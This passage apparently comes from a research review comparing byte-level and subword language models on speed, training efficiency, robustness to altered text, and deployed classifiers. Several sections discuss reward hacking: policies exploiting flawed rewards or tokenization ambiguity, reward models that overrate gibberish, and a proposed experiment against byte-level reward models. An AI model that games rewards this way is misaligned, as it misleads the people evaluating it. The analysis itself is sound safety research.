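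Bolmo is somewhat slower than Olmo 3 when its patches are as long as Olmo 3's tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, and took about 1 second to read 72,000 bytes, compared with 0.8 seconds. Bolmo gets faster with longer patches and overtakes Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, but its quality gradually falls. These speeds were measured on one request at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, and Minixhofer and colleagues say that doing this with Bolmo will need more work.

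Bolmo's developers also improved its instruction following without running reinforcement learning on it. They took a version of Olmo 3 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and added the resulting change in its weights to Bolmo's weights. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. If a subword model like Olmo 3 had learned to exploit a flawed reward, this method might also transfer that behavior to the byte-level model.

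### Efficiency when training from scratch

Gigant and colleagues assumed that byte-level models learn less from a given amount of computation than subword models, and tried to find out why. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that read bytes individually instead of grouping them into patches. In each experiment, they gave a byte-level model one advantage that subword models have and compared it with an ordinary byte-level model.

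| Advantage | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| Four times as much text for the same computation | Large gain, which lasted after the advantage ended |
| Markers at the start of each token | Clear gain, some of which lasted |
| Markers at the end of each token | Larger gain, but only while the markers were available |
| Positions counted in tokens instead of bytes | Gain only while available |
| 70 million extra embedding parameters | Small gain |
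| Error averaged per token instead of per byte | Almost none |
| Predicting whole tokens | Worse |

The end markers help so much partly because they give away information about the next byte. In English, for example, a space can only follow the end of a token.

Gigant and colleagues compared byte-level models only with each other, so they did not measure how far these models lag behind subword ones. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a byte-level model and a subword model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte-level model used fixed patches of four bytes, and the subword model had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens.

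The byte-level model's prediction error was about 5% higher, at 0.963 bits per byte against 0.916. The gap had narrowed from 0.113 after 2 billion bytes to 0.048 at the end, and might have narrowed further with more training. After fine-tuning, the byte-level model did better on character tasks (53.7% against 40.0%) but worse at recalling facts (7.0% against 16.5%). Maliyawala and Lisal ran each model only once, and the two started with differently scaled embeddings, which could account for part of the gap.

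Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*. They trained H-Nets and Llama-style subword models on English web text. An H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 51.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.5% for a subword model with 1.5 billion. Learned patches may work better than fixed ones. But H-Net also has a different type of layer in its encoder and decoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading bytes.

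How researchers score the models can also reverse their ranking. In Maliyawala and Lisal's main test, the subword model predicted code better than the byte-level one, with an error of 0.600 against 0.656. When they scored the same models on passages longer than the subword model had seen in training, its error rose to 0.843 and the byte-level model did much better.

Bolmo could get good results even if byte-level training is inefficient. As Gigant and colleagues point out, its large network had learned from tokens for almost all of its training. Its patches also preserve the two advantages that mattered most in their experiments, short sequences and token-like boundaries. Converting a subword model can therefore produce a good byte-level model with little further training, but the method's success is weak evidence of how efficiently a model learns from bytes alone.

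### Misspelled and spaced-out text

A scorer that reads bytes might handle unusual text better, because one wrong letter changes only one byte. Several studies have tested this with HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 25%. They alter the text in five ways: putting spaces between letters, dropping letters, repeating letters, randomly mixing upper and lower case, and capitalizing everything.

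In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 3.2 3B in two stages. After the first stage, the model read bytes but still wrote tokens, and the second stage gave it a byte-level output too. They then fine-tuned the original Llama, the half-converted model and an early version of the fully converted model on altered HellaSwag questions. The table shows accuracy on spaced-out text before and after fine-tuning, and average accuracy on the other four alterations after fine-tuning.

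| Model | Spaced-out text, before | Spaced-out text, after | Other alterations, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, tokens only | 46.62% | 46.59% | 59.90% |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 48.78% | 56.07% | 59.69% |
| Reads and writes bytes | 32.32% | 55.64% | 56.93% |

Both byte-reading models learned to handle spaced-out text, but the subword model did not improve. Bao and colleagues call this failure a "hard bottleneck" caused by the fixed vocabulary. On the other four kinds of alteration, however, the subword model did slightly better than the half-converted model and clearly better than the fully converted one.

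The word "hard" also seems too strong, since the small Llama model in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* learned to read unfamiliar token sequences. Bao and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three models, and a different rate might have helped the subword model.

Before this fine-tuning, converting a model to bytes had not made it more robust overall. Bao and colleagues use a robustness score that measures how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remains when the text changes. The original Llama scored 59.7, the half-converted model 59.1 and the finished byte-level model 55.4. The corresponding scores for Qwen3 4B were 68.3, 65.8 and 53.4.

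Patch boundaries may be part of the reason. Bao and colleagues found that their converted model consistently ended patches just before a space. When someone puts a space after every letter, almost every letter becomes its own patch, and the large network receives a sequence unlike those in its training data. The effect is similar to a tokenizer splitting a word into single characters.

A penalty meant to discourage boundaries at spaces narrowed the accuracy gap between normal and altered text from 19.6 to 14.5 percentage points, but only because accuracy fell more on normal text (from 72.9% to 58.5%) than on altered text (from 53.3% to 44.1%). Training on text without spaces had little effect.

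Models trained on bytes from the start show a more consistent advantage. Dang and colleagues' method gradually raises the target patch length from 5 bytes to about 6.5 during training, instead of fixing it at 6. The table shows HellaSwag accuracy for their largest models.

| Model | Normal text | Altered text | Share of lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.0% | 27.7% | 11% |
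| Byte-level, fixed target | 55.0% | 30.8% | 19% |
| Byte-level, rising target | 54.9% | 31.6% | 22% |

All three models score close to chance on altered text, so even the best is not robust in practice. More than half of its lead over the subword model comes from text in capitals, where it scored 39.7% against the subword model's 29.6%. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* also found byte-level models more robust than a subword model on these tests.

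The advantage extends to code. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested models with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. The byte-level model solved fewer of the original problems than the subword models, but its performance dropped much less when the researchers altered the prompts. Its advantage in robustness was largest for changes in spacing and indentation, the kind of harmless edit that, in *TokDrift*, made models mistranslate programs.

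### Whether bytes close the three gaps

In a plain byte-level model, each text has only one token sequence. "The" is always the bytes 84, 104, 101, so a policy cannot change its reward by splitting the word differently, and re-encoding its output gives the same sequence.

Bolmo's end-of-patch flags bring back some of the ambiguity. Each of the three bytes in "The" can come with or without a flag, so the model can write the word in eight ways. If training software stored only the text, Bolmo would have to place the patch boundaries again when it read the text back, and might place them differently. That would be a new form of retokenization drift, which developers could avoid by storing the flags. A length penalty would also reward a policy for writing fewer flags if it counted patches rather than bytes.

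Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that future models could learn their patch boundaries through reinforcement learning. The reward would then shape the segmentation directly. This could improve the patches, but it would also give a flawed reward another way to influence the model.

Byte-level models also have few under-trained tokens, since there are only 256 byte values and ordinary text uses most of them constantly. Thirteen values never occur in valid UTF-8, so they are absent from the training data of a model trained on valid text. If a policy produced one, the display software would usually replace it with a placeholder, and encoding the displayed text would give different bytes.

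Bolmo is again an exception, because it keeps Olmo 3's table of token embeddings. At each byte, it looks up the longest token in the old vocabulary that ends there and adds that token's embedding to the byte's own. A name that was an under-trained token in Olmo 3 could therefore still add a poorly learned vector to Bolmo's input. Minixhofer and colleagues say the table is optional, since a larger encoder generally achieves the same quality but requires more computation. Even without such a table, a rare name still appears infrequently in training, but the model can at least use the name's spelling.

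Byte counts still vary between languages, because UTF-8 needs several bytes for most characters outside the Latin alphabet. Arnett and colleagues cite ratios to English of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha and 3.94 for Shan. The worst token premiums are higher, but developers can lower them by building a better tokenizer, whereas the byte ratios follow from the encoding standard. MYTE, a proposed replacement for UTF-8, reduces the differences by assigning short codes to meaningful parts of words, but it requires a dictionary of those parts for each language.

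A length penalty per byte would treat English and Chinese about equally, because Chinese text uses fewer characters but most of them take three bytes each. It would still count an answer in Burmese as three and a half times as long as the same answer in English.

Text that looks the same on a screen can also reach a byte-level model as different bytes. Like the accented letters in Vietnamese, "é" can be stored in two ways, either as the bytes 195 and 169 or, with a separate accent, as 101, 204 and 129. A byte-level scorer could give the two forms different scores. Software can convert all such variants to one form first, but that works equally well with a subword tokenizer.

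Many scoring errors do not depend on how a model divides text. The reward models that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers received the gibberish in canonical tokens, and a byte-level reward model could also overrate strings unlike anything in its training data. A judge that accepts "Solution" as an answer would have the same flaw if it processed the word as eight bytes.

### Byte-level models in use

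Subword tokenization is still standard for large language models. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that every leading model relied on it, and Maliyawala and Lisal described it as the default in November 2026. No leading deployed language model is publicly known to be byte-level. Besides Bolmo, developers have released the weights of a few byte-level models of similar size, including EvaByte, TFree-Hat and a 7-billion-parameter BLT. Bolmo 7B beat all three on average in code, mathematics and character tasks.

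Classifiers that read characters or bytes have had more practical use. In *Charformer* (2021), character-level models outperformed a subword model at rating the toxicity of online comments on two datasets. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues used the Charformer design for Google's comment-rating service in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). They report that a single byte-level model for many languages outperformed strong baselines, including on comments that mixed languages or disguised words but stayed readable to people. Google put the model into production. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which gives no technical reason for the closure.

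Google also tested a spam filter without a subword vocabulary. *RETVec* (2023) describes an experiment that took a version of a model from Gmail's filtering system and replaced only its tokenizer with a character-level encoder. At the same false-alarm rate, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed. Recall rose by about half a percentage point, which implies that the share of missed spam fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%. The new version also ran faster.

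Spammers and abusive commenters have a reason to write text that a classifier misreads, so both studies are relevant tests of input chosen by outsiders. But the studies used fixed collections of text, not the output of a policy in training.

No one appears to have published a trial that trains a policy against a byte-level reward model or safety classifier, and none of the byte-level models described here served as a reasoning monitor. Bolmo would make such a trial fairly easy. Researchers could train one reward model from Bolmo 7B and another from Olmo 3 7B, using the same human preferences, and then train copies of one policy against each. Olmo 3 would first need the same additional training as Bolmo, so that the two differed as little as possible except in how they process text. If the policy trained against the byte-level model gained less undeserved reward across several runs, the tokenizer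 would be a likely cause of the difference.
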